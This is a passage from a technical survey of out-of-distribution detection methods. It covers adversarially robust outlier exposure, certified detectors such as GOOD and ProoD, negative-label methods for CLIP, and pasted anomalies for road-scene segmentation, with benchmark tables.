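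More outliers do not solve this, because a ball in 3,072 dimensions has far too many directions to cover by sampling. The remedy is to replace the loss at each outlier $x'$ with the highest loss anywhere in its ball:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log f_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{out}}}\Big[\max_{u \in B(x',\epsilon)} \ell_{\text{out}}(u)\Big]$$

Each training step runs a gradient search for the worst image in the ball, then trains the network on the image it finds. DivOE uses a similar search, but to make the outliers more varied.

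Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) introduced this objective as ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training) in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their outlier loss is the logarithm of the network's highest class probability. Their outliers were smoothed noise, half of it made by shuffling the pixels of training images. For comparison, they trained another network on the same kind of noise without the worst-case search.

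On CIFAR-10, the network trained without the search gave new noise images an average confidence of 10%, the lowest possible. But when Hein and colleagues searched a ball of radius 0.3 around each noise image, the network's average confidence rose to 98.5%, and its AUROC was 3.2%. Under the same search, ACET had an average confidence of 11.2% and an AUROC of 99.9%. Its classification error was 8.4%, slightly lower than the 8.9% from ordinary training.

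However, ACET's robustness around noise did not improve its detection of CIFAR-100 photographs, where its AUROC was 85.2%, compared with 85.6% for ordinary training. Later researchers therefore combined the worst-case loss with real outliers.

### Protecting familiar images too

ALOE, the method of Chen and colleagues, also trains on the worst case within a ball around each familiar image, which is the point with the highest ordinary classification loss. It takes its outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images and uses the same outlier loss as standard OE. The table shows AUROC when the attacker alters both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 1/255.

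| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, MSP | 91.6% | 10.3% | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Standard OE | 98.5% | 25.1% | 87.7% | 2.9% |
| Worst-case familiar images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% | 71.8% | 41.3% |
| Worst-case familiar images, unaltered outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% | 84.6% | 53.8% |
| ALOE | 98.3% | 91.3% | 83.7% | 61.2% |

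Much of the robustness comes from training on worst-case familiar images. Even without any outliers, this helped far more than standard OE, probably because it makes the whole network less sensitive to small changes.

The 91.3% also makes the detector look better than it would be in use. With the threshold set to accept 95% of the attacked familiar images, ALOE accepted 54% of the attacked outliers on CIFAR-10 and 92% on CIFAR-100. Without an attack, it accepted 5% and 62%.

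### Earlier defenses under stronger attacks

A radius of 1/255 is small, and some earlier tests had a more basic flaw. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) points out that they attacked the classifier's choice of class instead of the detector's score. OSAD, one of the defenses tested this way, had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attacker targeted its classifications, but 54.4% when the attacker targeted its detection score.

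They retested the defenses with direct attacks and a radius of 8/255, after training them for that radius. These are some of their AUROC figures for CIFAR-10, averaged over eight test sets:

| Method | Clean | Familiar images attacked | Outliers attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, feature distances | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
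| Robust classifier (HAT), feature distances | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

The detector that did best on clean images did worst when both groups were attacked. ATOM, which trains on mined and perturbed outliers, was designed only for outlier attacks, and it did poorly even against those at this radius. ALOE's clean AUROC was also well below the 98.3% that Chen and colleagues reported at 1/255. The test sets differ, but training with a larger perturbation ball probably caused part of the drop.

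Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD (adversarially trained discriminator), which uses the internal features of a classifier already made resistant to attacks by a technique called HAT. A generator produces artificial outlier features, and a discriminator learns to separate the features of familiar images from both the generated features and those of real outliers, which were photographs of food. During training, ATD perturbs the familiar images and the real outliers but not the generated features.

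The robust features matter most. With features from an ordinary classifier, the AUROC was 2.9% when both groups were attacked. With HAT features, it was 51.1% with ordinary training of the discriminator and 69.3% with worst-case training. On CIFAR-100, ATD's AUROC was 87.7% on clean images and 55.3% with both groups attacked, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

An attacker who doesn't know ATD's weights can prepare the altered images using another network and hope they also fool ATD. On CIFAR-10, this worked much less well, and ATD's AUROC never fell below 86.5%. Keeping the weights secret seems to help, although this test used a weaker, single-step attack.

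### Better outliers for robust training

*RODEO* (2025) attributes the weakness of earlier robust training to the outliers used. It hypothesizes that outliers need to be varied, close to the familiar data in content and style, and still clearly different from the familiar classes. The method synthesizes outliers to meet these conditions, then trains a classifier to separate them from familiar data under attack. The paper reports a significant improvement in robust detection.

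The third condition matters for any worst-case method. If the outlier set contains a picture of a cat, worst-case training lowers the network's confidence throughout the ball around that picture, so it reduces confidence on real cats more than standard OE does.

Botschen, Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adversarial Outlier Exposure*, use a cheaper search. They took about 10,000 images from a GAN trained on the familiar data and moved each one by a single gradient step that lowers its energy, which makes it look more familiar. They then fine-tuned a classifier with the standard uniform target on these altered images. The table gives clean AUROC with the energy score, and classification accuracy:

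| Training | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, accuracy | CIFAR-100, AUROC | CIFAR-100, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard OE on GAN images | 93.8% | 94.5% | 84.4% | 75.5% |
| With random noise added | 96.6% | 94.5% | 91.1% | 75.0% |
| With the adversarial step | 96.8% | 94.4% | 93.7% | 74.8% |

Random noise gave most of the gain in clean detection, so the adversarial direction mattered only on CIFAR-100, and there modestly.

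Under attack, the adversarially trained networks lost AUROC more slowly than standard OE and stayed above 50% at every perturbation size tested. This is weaker evidence of robustness than it sounds, because Botschen and colleagues attacked only the outliers, used a single gradient step, and targeted the outlier loss rather than the energy score the detector used. The OSAD result shows how much an attack on the wrong target can overstate a defense's robustness. Botschen and colleagues also found that training against a stronger, multi-step search gave worse results than training against the single-step attack.

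### Surviving an attack and having a proof

A detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Meinke and colleagues broke two published defenses with better-adapted attacks. An attack has to suit the detector's score, so *HALO* (2025), a later robust detector, comes with separate attacks for ATOM's reject class and ATD's discriminator.

Attacks on outliers can also stall before they find an image that makes the network confident, even if one exists in the ball. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) explain that every unit in some layer may return zero around an outlier, which makes the gradient zero too. They used up to 500 steps from five starting points, along with images that had fooled other networks, and still warn that their results may overstate robustness. ATD's 69.3% came from an attack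 with 100 steps and one starting point, so it should count as an upper limit.

A certified method instead proves that the network's confidence stays below some value everywhere in the ball. GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection), by Bitterwolf and colleagues, does this with interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range of values the attacker can give it, then computes bounds on every unit's output, layer by layer.

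Take a unit that computes $\max(0,\; 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 0.1)$. At $x_1 = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.3$, its output is 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, $x_1$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and $x_2$ anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4. For the upper bound, use the top of the range where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative:

$$2(0.7) - 3(0.2) + 0.1 = 0.9$$

For the lower bound, do the reverse:

$$2(0.5) - 3(0.4) + 0.1 = -0.1$$

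The ReLU turns this into zero, so the unit's output lies between 0 and 0.9 for every permitted change. The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs.

The bounds are valid but can be loose, because the method does not track how units depend on one another. If two units both compute the function above, their difference is always zero, but the intervals only bound it between $-0.9$ and $0.9$. This looseness tends to accumulate with depth.

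At the last layer, the method bounds the difference between every pair of logits. If $\Delta_{cj}$ is the upper bound on $l_c - l_j$ over the ball, then

$$\max_{u \in B(x,\epsilon)} \max_c f_c(u) \;\le\; \max_c \frac{1}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\Delta_{cj}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the network's confidence can't exceed 23%. If the difference can be as large as 5, the bound on confidence rises to 94%, which is nearly useless. GOOD trains the network to make these differences small around outliers.

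Like standard OE, GOOD has trouble with outlier sets that contain familiar classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues found pictures of CIFAR-10 classes in their outliers even after removing the CIFAR images themselves. They therefore trained some versions by applying the worst-case bound only to the outliers with the lowest bounds in each batch, and an ordinary loss to the rest. GOOD-80 applies the worst-case bound to 80% of the outliers and GOOD-100 to all of them.

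The table compares the methods when the attacker alters only the outliers. "Guaranteed" AUROC uses the proven upper bound on each outlier's confidence. All methods, including ACET, were trained on 80 Million Tiny Images.

| Familiar data and outliers | Training | Accuracy | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN and CIFAR-10, radius 0.03 | Standard OE | 95.5% | 100.0% | 62.5% | 0.0% |
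| | ACET | 96.0% | 100.0% | 99.5% | 0.0% |
| | GOOD-100 | 96.3% | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, radius 0.01 | Standard OE | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0.0% |
| | ACET | 89.3% | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| | GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| | GOOD-100 | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The true worst case lies between the last two columns. For GOOD-100 on house numbers, these differ by only 0.3 points, so the worst case is known almost exactly. For ACET on CIFAR-10, it could be anywhere from 0% to 74.5%. Interval bounds are usually very loose for networks that weren't trained with them, so the 0% doesn't prove that ACET fails. ACET may well be more robust than GOOD on CIFAR-10, but nobody has shown it.

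GOOD's guarantees on CIFAR-10 are also weak in absolute terms. A guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% is below the 50% that random scoring would give, and GOOD-100 exceeds 50% only by losing much of its ability to detect unperturbed outliers.

### The cost in accuracy

Bitterwolf and colleagues emphasize that GOOD loses almost no accuracy compared with other methods on the same network. But that network is shallow, because interval bounds become too loose in deeper ones. Its accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10 is well below the roughly 95% that Hendrycks and colleagues reached with standard OE in 2018.

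Certifying classifications of familiar images lowers accuracy far more than certifying low confidence on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a network with certified classifications that reached only 71.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a radius of 2/255. The loss is probably larger because the network has to keep choosing the right class everywhere around a familiar image, whereas around an outlier it can satisfy the guarantee by giving all classes nearly equal probabilities.

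Meinke and colleagues' method, ProoD, avoids the limit on depth by certifying only a small part of the system. A binary discriminator estimates the probability $p(i|x)$ that an input is familiar, and a separate classifier of any size gives the class probabilities $p(c|x,i)$. ProoD multiplies the two and divides the remaining probability, $1 - p(i|x)$, equally among the $k$ classes, which is the formula for the ideal output of standard OE.

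A class probability can't exceed one, so if interval bounds prove that $p(i|u) \le q$ for every $u$ in the ball, the combined confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{k} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{k}\Big)q$$

With ten classes and $q = 0.2$, the limit is 28%, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain. A detector that rejects everything below 50% would reject every altered version of that outlier within the ball.

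Meinke and colleagues first train the discriminator, using its ordinary output on familiar images and the proven upper bound on its output for outliers. They then freeze it and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output. The classifier usually already has low confidence on unaltered outliers. If an attack raises that confidence, the discriminator still limits the confidence of the combined output.

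The same limit applies to familiar images. If the discriminator gives a photo of a dog only a 50% chance of being familiar, the combined confidence can't exceed 55%. To reduce this problem, Meinke and colleagues add a constant shift to the discriminator's logit, but this weakens the guarantee. A shift of 3 raises a bound of $q = 0.2$ to 0.83 and the limit on confidence from 28% to 85%. They choose the shift after training the discriminator because, if it were learned, training would keep increasing it to raise confidence on familiar images until no guarantee remained.

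They report almost no loss of accuracy or of detection performance on unperturbed inputs. They also force the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative and prove that this makes the combined confidence low far from the training data, which fixes the weakness of ReLU networks that Vernekar and colleagues described. ACET makes extreme confidence harder to reach at such distances but can't prevent it.

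These certificates cover only small pixel changes, not rotations or added stickers. They are also useful only when the network already gives low confidence on the unaltered input. GOOD-100, trained on handwritten digits with web photographs as outliers, reached a clean AUROC of 99.0% on handwritten letters, compared with 92.7% for standard OE. Under attack with a radius of 0.3, its AUROC fell to 53.8%, and its guaranteed AUROC was 3.3%. On grayscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like digits, the guaranteed AUROC at the same radius was 99.4%.

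## Negative labels and prompts in vision-language models

All the methods so far represent outliers as images or image features. Models that compare images with text can use words instead. For example, adding the word "zebra" prepares a detector for zebras without any pictures of them.

### How CLIP matches an image to text

The best known of these vision-language models is CLIP, which consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, called its embedding, and the text encoder turns a phrase into a vector of the same length. OpenAI trained both on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image's vector is closer in direction to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions. The measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It could range from $-1$ to 1, but Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Negative Label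 Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* that it is typically about 0.3 for a matching pair and 0.1 for a mismatched one.

To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat", and picks the phrase most similar to the image. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images of the classes. Dividing the similarities by a temperature $\tau$ and applying softmax turns them into probabilities. MCM, a method from 2022, uses the highest probability as its familiarity score, so it is CLIP's version of the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Like MSP, this score can be high even when none of the known classes fits the image.

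Text can stand in for outlier images because the text and image encoders map into the same space. The phrase "a photo of a zebra" is closer in that space to pictures of zebras than to pictures of horses. Adding it to the list of labels therefore lowers the probability of "horse" when the picture shows a zebra, so the phrase works like a reject class without extra training.

### Supplying the outliers' names

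In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) gave CLIP two lists of labels, one naming the known classes and the other naming the test outliers. They applied softmax across both lists together and used the total probability of the known classes as the score.

| Familiar data | Test novelty | AUROC, known names only | Outlier names added | AUROC, with outlier names |
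|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | the ten CIFAR-10 classes | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | the 100 CIFAR-100 classes | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.1% | "number" | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 96.9% | "number" | 99.95% |

(The first two rows end at the same figure because swapping the two lists only reverses the score.)

In 2018, outlier exposure with web photographs barely helped on the near-OOD test of CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 75.7%. Fort and colleagues also sorted these images themselves and estimated human performance at about 96%.

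However, CLIP received the name of every class it had to reject, so this experiment doesn't test how well it detects outliers that aren't known in advance. The setup is closer to training on the test outliers. The result is mainly useful as an upper bound for methods that have to guess the names.

### NegLabel

Jiang and colleagues replace the true names with a large vocabulary. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet, the same lexical database that supplied the search terms for 80 Million Tiny Images, and looks for words that are far from all the known labels. For each candidate word with text embedding $\tilde{e}_i$, it computes a distance to the $K$ known labels, whose embeddings are $e_1, \dots, e_K$:

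$$d_i = \text{percentile}_{\eta}\big(\{-\cos(\tilde{e}_i, e_k)\}_{k=1}^{K}\big)$$

It then keeps the $M$ words with the largest distances as negative labels, where $M$ is 10,000 by default. With $\eta = 0.05$ and 1,000 known classes, $d_i$ is roughly the distance to the 50th-nearest known label. If it used the nearest label instead, one odd class name could rule out words that are far from every other class name.

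For an image with embedding $h$, the score is the share of the softmax that falls on known labels:

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{\cos(h, e_i)/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\cos(h, \tilde{e}_j)/\tau}}$$

Suppose an image matches two known labels at 0.24 and 0.20, and three negative labels at 0.26, 0.21 and 0.19. With $\tau = 0.01$, a label that leads another by 0.04 is $e^4$, or about 55, times as probable. If the softmax includes only the known labels, the top one gets 98%, so MCM at this temperature would treat the image as clearly familiar. Adding the negative labels reduces the combined probability of the two known labels to 12%.

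The low temperature is essential. At $\tau = 1$, the known labels in this example would get 40% because they are two of the five labels, and the figure would hardly change from image to image. Jiang and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran the method of Fort and colleagues on ImageNet-1K with the true outlier names. FPR95 (in this section, always the share of unfamiliar images accepted) was 64.2% at a temperature of 1 and 14.7% at 0.01.

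When the numerator sums over all the known labels, the score estimates the probability that the image is familiar, which Bitterwolf and colleagues call $s_1$. Using only the top known label in the numerator would give $s_2$. Jiang and colleagues prefer the sum because CLIP often confuses similar classes, such as huskies and malamutes, and the sum stays high however the probability is split between them. In their comparison, the two scores performed about equally, with the sum slightly better on AUROC and slightly worse on FPR95.

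### How many words, and which ones

A simple model explains why more negative labels should help. Suppose each label matches a familiar image with probability $p_1$ and an unfamiliar image with a higher probability $p_2$, independently of the others. With $M$ labels, the average number of matches differs by $M(p_2 - p_1)$ between the two groups, while the standard deviations grow only with $\sqrt{M}$. If $p_1$ is 1% and $p_2$ is 2%, then 100 labels give averages of 1 and 2 matches, with standard deviations of about 1 and 1.4, so the groups overlap heavily. With 10,000 labels, the averages are 100 and 200 and the standard deviations are about 10 and 14, so the groups hardly overlap.

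Real words aren't independent, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit has to stop somewhere. They measured FPR95 on ImageNet-1K, averaged over four sets of unfamiliar images:

| Negative labels | Farthest words | Random words |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.2% | 45.0% |
| 1,000 | 36.1% | 35.7% |
| 10,000 | 25.4% | 34.7% |
| 50,000 | 31.7% | 34.0% |

The 100 farthest words are useless, apparently because they are far from every photograph, familiar or not. Similarly, image outliers that the network already rejects add little. Beyond 10,000 words, the added words are closer to the known labels, and some fit familiar images. Mining improves on a random choice by about nine points at best. MCM, which has no negative labels, accepts 43.9%, so 10,000 random words account for about half of the total improvement, and mining accounts for the rest.

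### Outlier classes from a language model

Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ask a language model for the negative labels. Their method, EOE, also trains nothing. Its instructions depend on the kind of novelty expected:

- For far-OOD data, the language model sorts the known classes into broad categories, then lists classes that look like these categories but have no direct relation to them.
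- For near-OOD data, it suggests a few lookalikes for each known class, from different domains.
- For fine-grained tasks, it lists other members of the same group, such as bird species missing from the known set.

The score is the top known label's softmax probability minus a penalty, which is $\beta = 0.25$ times the top outlier label's probability. On ImageNet-1K with 500 outlier labels, adding the labels to the softmax without the penalty lowered FPR95 from 42.8% to 37.5%, and including the penalty lowered it to 30.1%. The formula has no temperature, which probably explains why adding the labels alone reduced FPR95 so little.

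An unfamiliar image can be rejected even if the language model didn't propose its true class. In one test, CLIP matched pictures of steam locomotives most closely to "submarine", a label the language model had proposed, and this was enough to reject them. Detection got worse when Cao and colleagues asked for classes that look different from the known ones, or left appearance out of the prompt. NegLabel works with words far from the known labels, but it uses 20 times as many, so it probably still works when many of them never match anything.

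The two approaches can also be combined. *NegAS* (2026), a method for finding unfamiliar objects within a picture, has a language model propose candidate labels and keeps those whose minimum similarity to the known labels is lowest. This rule is strange, if the description is accurate. With "car" and "cat" as known labels, "kitten" could pass because it is unlike "car". It would be safer to keep the candidates whose maximum similarity is lowest. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (2024) condenses a large set of outlier labels into a small number of prototypes and also generates some hard ones.

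### Training the prompts or the text encoder

Other methods train part of the system. Prompt learning leaves both of CLIP's encoders unchanged and replaces words in the prompt, such as "a photo of a", with vectors that training can adjust. LoCoOp, from 2023, does this with a few labeled images per class. CLIP produces features for small patches of an image, and LoCoOp treats a patch as background if the image's correct class isn't among the patch's best matches. Training then makes the probabilities of the known classes more even on these patches. This is close to standard outlier exposure (OE), except that the outliers are the backgrounds of familiar images.

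NegPrompt learns negative prompts, which mean the opposite of the known classes, and checks how closely an image matches them. CLIPN trains a second text encoder, called a "no" encoder, and compares the image with the outputs of both encoders. According to *NegRefine* (2025), the "no" encoder helps CLIP handle phrases such as "not containing a cat". Training it takes a large additional collection of captioned images, whereas NegLabel needs only a few minutes to mine its words and about a millisecond per image.

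Textual outlier exposure uses text to train a detector of unfamiliar images. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists three kinds of textual outlier: single words, descriptions and whole captions. *Textual Training for the Hassle-Free Removal of Unwanted Visual Data* (2024) trains a detector without images, using only text that defines the familiar data and a broad collection of other text, and applies it to both unfamiliar and hateful images. This relies on images and text sharing an embedding space. Even a matching caption is far from its image in that space, since a cosine similarity of 0.3 between them corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees. A boundary that separates two groups of texts may therefore separate the corresponding images less well.

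AdaNeg, from 2024, leaves the network unchanged but adapts the negatives during deployment. It starts from NegLabel's words, stores features of test images that the current score clearly marks as familiar or unfamiliar, and compares later images with both the words and the stored features. It can therefore adjust to the unfamiliar images it encounters, much like the methods that train on wild data. But an image misjudged early on can enter the memory and affect later decisions.

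### Results on ImageNet

The table shows FPR95 on four far-OOD test sets, with all 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as familiar data. Every method uses a CLIP model of the same size. Cao and colleagues reported the first three rows, and Jiang and colleagues reported the last three.

| Method | Plants (iNaturalist) | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 30.9% | 37.6% | 44.7% | 57.9% | 42.8% |
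| CLIPN | 19.1% | 25.7% | 32.1% | 44.6% | 30.4% |
| EOE | 12.3% | 20.4% | 30.2% | 57.5% | 30.1% |
| MCM | 32.2% | 38.8% | 46.2% | 58.5% | 43.9% |
| NegLabel | 1.9% | 20.5% | 35.6% | 43.6% | 25.4% |
| True outlier names | 1.5% | 7.1% | 25.3% | 24.9% | 14.7% |

NegLabel also did better than outliers synthesized in feature space. On a fine-tuned CLIP, VOS averaged 41.3% and NPOS 37.9%.

Much of NegLabel's lead over EOE and CLIPN comes from the plant images. ImageNet-1K has many animals and foods, so plant names are far from most of its labels, and the mining seems to select them early. With only 200 negative labels, NegLabel accepted 2.6% of the plant images but 50.9% of the SUN scenes. Scenes are harder because they often contain objects from known classes.

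NegLabel's advantage over MCM was larger still when the familiar images were sketches of ImageNet classes. MCM then accepted 70.1% of unfamiliar images, while NegLabel accepted 27.4%. With sketches, CLIP spreads probability across more of the known classes, which lowers MCM's score but not NegLabel's, because NegLabel adds up the probabilities of all known classes. But Jiang and colleagues set a new threshold for the sketches, so this result doesn't show that a threshold chosen on photographs would accept them.

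Near-OOD results are harder to compare because the main tests use small subsets of ImageNet. One test has ten familiar classes and 20 similar unfamiliar ones, with pairs such as horses and zebras. EOE lowered FPR95 from 5.0% to 4.2% on this test, and from 17.4% to 13.9% with the two sets reversed. NegLabel's FPR95 was 5.1% and 4.6% on the same two tests. With 100 familiar classes and ten unfamiliar ones, its FPR95 was still 40.2%, compared with 60.0% for MCM.

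*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (2023) sorts classes outside the full ImageNet-1K set into levels by how hard they are to detect. CLIP, scored by plain similarity, beat 96% of the other models on average. Its advantage came from the easier levels, and it fell behind competing models past level six. The test used no negative labels, so it doesn't show how much they would help with the hardest classes.

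Cao and colleagues also split four specialized datasets in half by class, which makes for a much harder test. These are the FPR95 figures:

| Dataset | MCM | CLIPN | EOE | True outlier names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird species | 83.6% | 73.5% | 74.7% | 61.2% |
| Car models | 84.0% | 53.3% | 76.8% | 58.3% |
| Dishes | 43.4% | 43.3% | 38.0% | 11.3% |
| Pet breeds | 63.9% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 29.2% |

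Better guesses at the missing names could help a lot with dishes and pets. With birds, CLIP accepted 61.2% of the unfamiliar images even when given every correct name, so the main limit there is its inability to distinguish the species.

### Negative labels that fit familiar images

A negative label can correctly describe a familiar picture. If "dog" is a known class, "fur" or "leash" may describe a photo of a dog just as well. These false negatives are similar to familiar images in a collected outlier set, and choosing negative labels far from the known ones gives only rough protection against them.

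NegLabel limits the effect of false negatives by dividing its 10,000 words into 100 groups, scoring the image against each group separately, and averaging the scores. Suppose a familiar image matches its own label at 0.30, one false negative at 0.31 and all other negative labels at 0.20. Scoring it against all the words at once gives 24%. With groups, the false negative lowers only one of the 100 scores, and the average is 99%. Grouping lowered FPR95 on ImageNet-1K from 28.2% to 25.4%. But an unfamiliar image with only one good match among the negative labels would get the same high average, so the method depends on unfamiliar images matching many of them.

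Cao and colleagues also had to deal with false negatives. With 20 ImageNet classes as the familiar data, they discarded any proposed label whose similarity to a known class name was above 0.85. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that such rules of thumb don't capture how words are related in meaning and have trouble with difficult false negatives. It treats the mined words as a biased sample of true negatives and corrects for the bias. It reports the best results so far on several benchmarks.

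### Dependence on the vocabulary and the prompt

Jiang and colleagues also tried other sources of words. FPR95 rose from 25.4% to 30.6% with nouns and adjectives from another English word list. It was 47.8% with English Wikipedia titles and 54.7% with French ones. They call these results reasonable, but both Wikipedia figures are worse than the 43.9% that MCM gets without negative labels. The loss was greatest on textures, where FPR95 with English titles was 86.7%, perhaps because few article titles describe what a surface looks like.

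The phrase around each label matters almost as much. NegLabel's main results, including the FPR95 of 25.4%, use the pattern "The nice cat." With the usual "A photo of a cat.", FPR95 was 36.8%, worse than the 31.1% that Jiang and colleagues report for CLIPN. They compared the prompts on the same test sets they used for the main results, so the 25.4% may be somewhat optimistic for a new task.

EOE depends instead on the language model's knowledge. Cao and colleagues warn that the model may produce poor outliers for classes that are very specialized or too new to appear in its training data. They suggest first asking the model whether it understands the classes and falling back on MCM if it answers no, but its answer may be wrong.

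### What "unseen" means for a model trained on the web

CLIP's training data almost certainly included images of zebras, and the captions probably named many of them, so a zebra is not outside its training distribution in the usual sense. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) acknowledges this and instead defines an image as unfamiliar if it belongs to none of the classes the user has listed, whatever the pretraining data contained.

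WordNet raises the same issue, since it may contain the names of the test outliers. Jiang and colleagues consider this fair if the vocabulary is large enough, just as researchers accept zero-shot classification tests on classes the model may have seen in pretraining. This defense is reasonable for a user who wants to know whether a picture shows something on a list, because most pictures such a system receives will show things with common names. But the tests are weak evidence of how the method handles objects that were absent from the web when CLIP was trained, or that have no name.

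In other experiments, Fort and colleagues took image networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which covers most of the objects in CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100. When CIFAR-10 images served as the unfamiliar inputs, a network pretrained with ImageNet's labels reached an AUROC of 93.1% and one pretrained without labels reached 88.8%, although both classified CIFAR-100 equally well. Earlier exposure to the names of similar objects seems to account for part of the difference.

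They also ran a stricter test of novelty, using DNA sequences from bacteria. The known classes were bacteria discovered before 2011, and the novel classes were bacteria discovered after 2016, none of which appeared in pretraining. Pretraining raised the AUROC from 64.8% to 77.5%, still far below the figures for photographs. DNA and photographs are too different for a direct comparison, and the DNA model was much smaller than CLIP. Even so, testing on classes that date from after the pretraining data would better show how these methods handle things that are actually new.

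## Pasting synthetic anomalies into road scenes

Most of the methods so far score an image as a whole. This is little help to a self-driving car whose camera shows a street, some buildings and a crate that has fallen off a truck, because almost all of the scene is familiar and the car has to locate the crate within it.

Semantic segmentation networks give every pixel a class, such as road, sky or person. Research on road anomalies mostly uses networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs from German cities labelled with 19 classes. These networks have a separate softmax at each pixel, so the MSP can score pixels as well as whole images, but it works badly on pixels. Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues (2018) found in *Discriminative out-of-distribution detection for semantic segmentation* that confidence is low mainly on the borders between classes, on small objects and in the distance.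 Nearly every street photograph contains such pixels, so they cause many false alarms.

### Counting pixels and counting obstacles

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two sets of real photographs. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 web pictures with animals, unusual vehicles and other unfamiliar objects anywhere in the scene. RoadObstacle21 has 327 pictures of objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps lying on the road, and its evaluation covers only the road area.

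In RoadObstacle21, obstacles cover 0.12% of the pixels and the road around them covers 39%, so there are about 326 road pixels for each obstacle pixel. A detector that catches 95% of obstacle pixels and wrongly flags 1% of road pixels has a precision of only 23%. AUROC doesn't reflect this low precision, so the main pixel measure is AUPR, on which random guessing would score about 0.3%. FPR95 in this section is the share of familiar pixels that the detector flags when it catches 95% of anomalous ones.

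Both measures favor large objects. If a cow covers 40,000 pixels and a lost box covers 400, a detector that misses the whole box still catches 99% of the anomalous pixels. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions, using two kinds of overlap:

- For each real obstacle, take all the flagged regions that touch it. The overlap is the number of pixels they share with the obstacle, divided by the number of pixels in either. Pixels that belong to other obstacles don't count against it.
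- For each flagged region, the overlap is the share of its pixels that are really anomalous.

Suppose an obstacle has 100 pixels and the detector flags 60 of them, plus 20 pixels of road. The first overlap is 60/120, or 50%, and the second is 60/80, or 75%. An obstacle counts as found if its overlap exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and a flagged region counts as a false alarm if its overlap does not. With TP obstacles found, FN missed and FP false alarms, the score is

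$$F_1(\tau) = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FN} + \text{FP}}$$

The benchmark averages this over thresholds from 25% to 75%. A small box then counts as much as a cow.

### Why the outliers go inside the street

The first detector by Bevandić and colleagues was a separate network that learned to tell pixels of street photographs from pixels of ImageNet pictures. It worked well on entirely unfamiliar images but failed on unfamiliar objects in a street, because no training image contained both kinds of pixels. They then shrank the part of each ImageNet picture that shows the labeled object, pasted it at a random place in a street photograph, and trained the network to flag the pasted pixels. On street scenes with pasted animals covering at least 10% of the image, AUPR rose from 13.1% to 87.9%.

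Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021), in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images*, compared several losses, tested on driving scenes with pasted animals. Segmentation quality is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between each class's predicted and true regions divided by their combined area, averaged over the classes.

| Training | AUPR on pasted animals | Segmentation quality |
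|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP | 5.0% | 50.6% |
| Separate outlier output, whole outlier images only | 3.5% | 46.3% |
| Separate outlier output, with pasting | 34.9% | 47.9% |
| Uniform target, with pasting | 33.8% | 47.8% |
| Reject class, with pasting | 25.6% | 46.2% |
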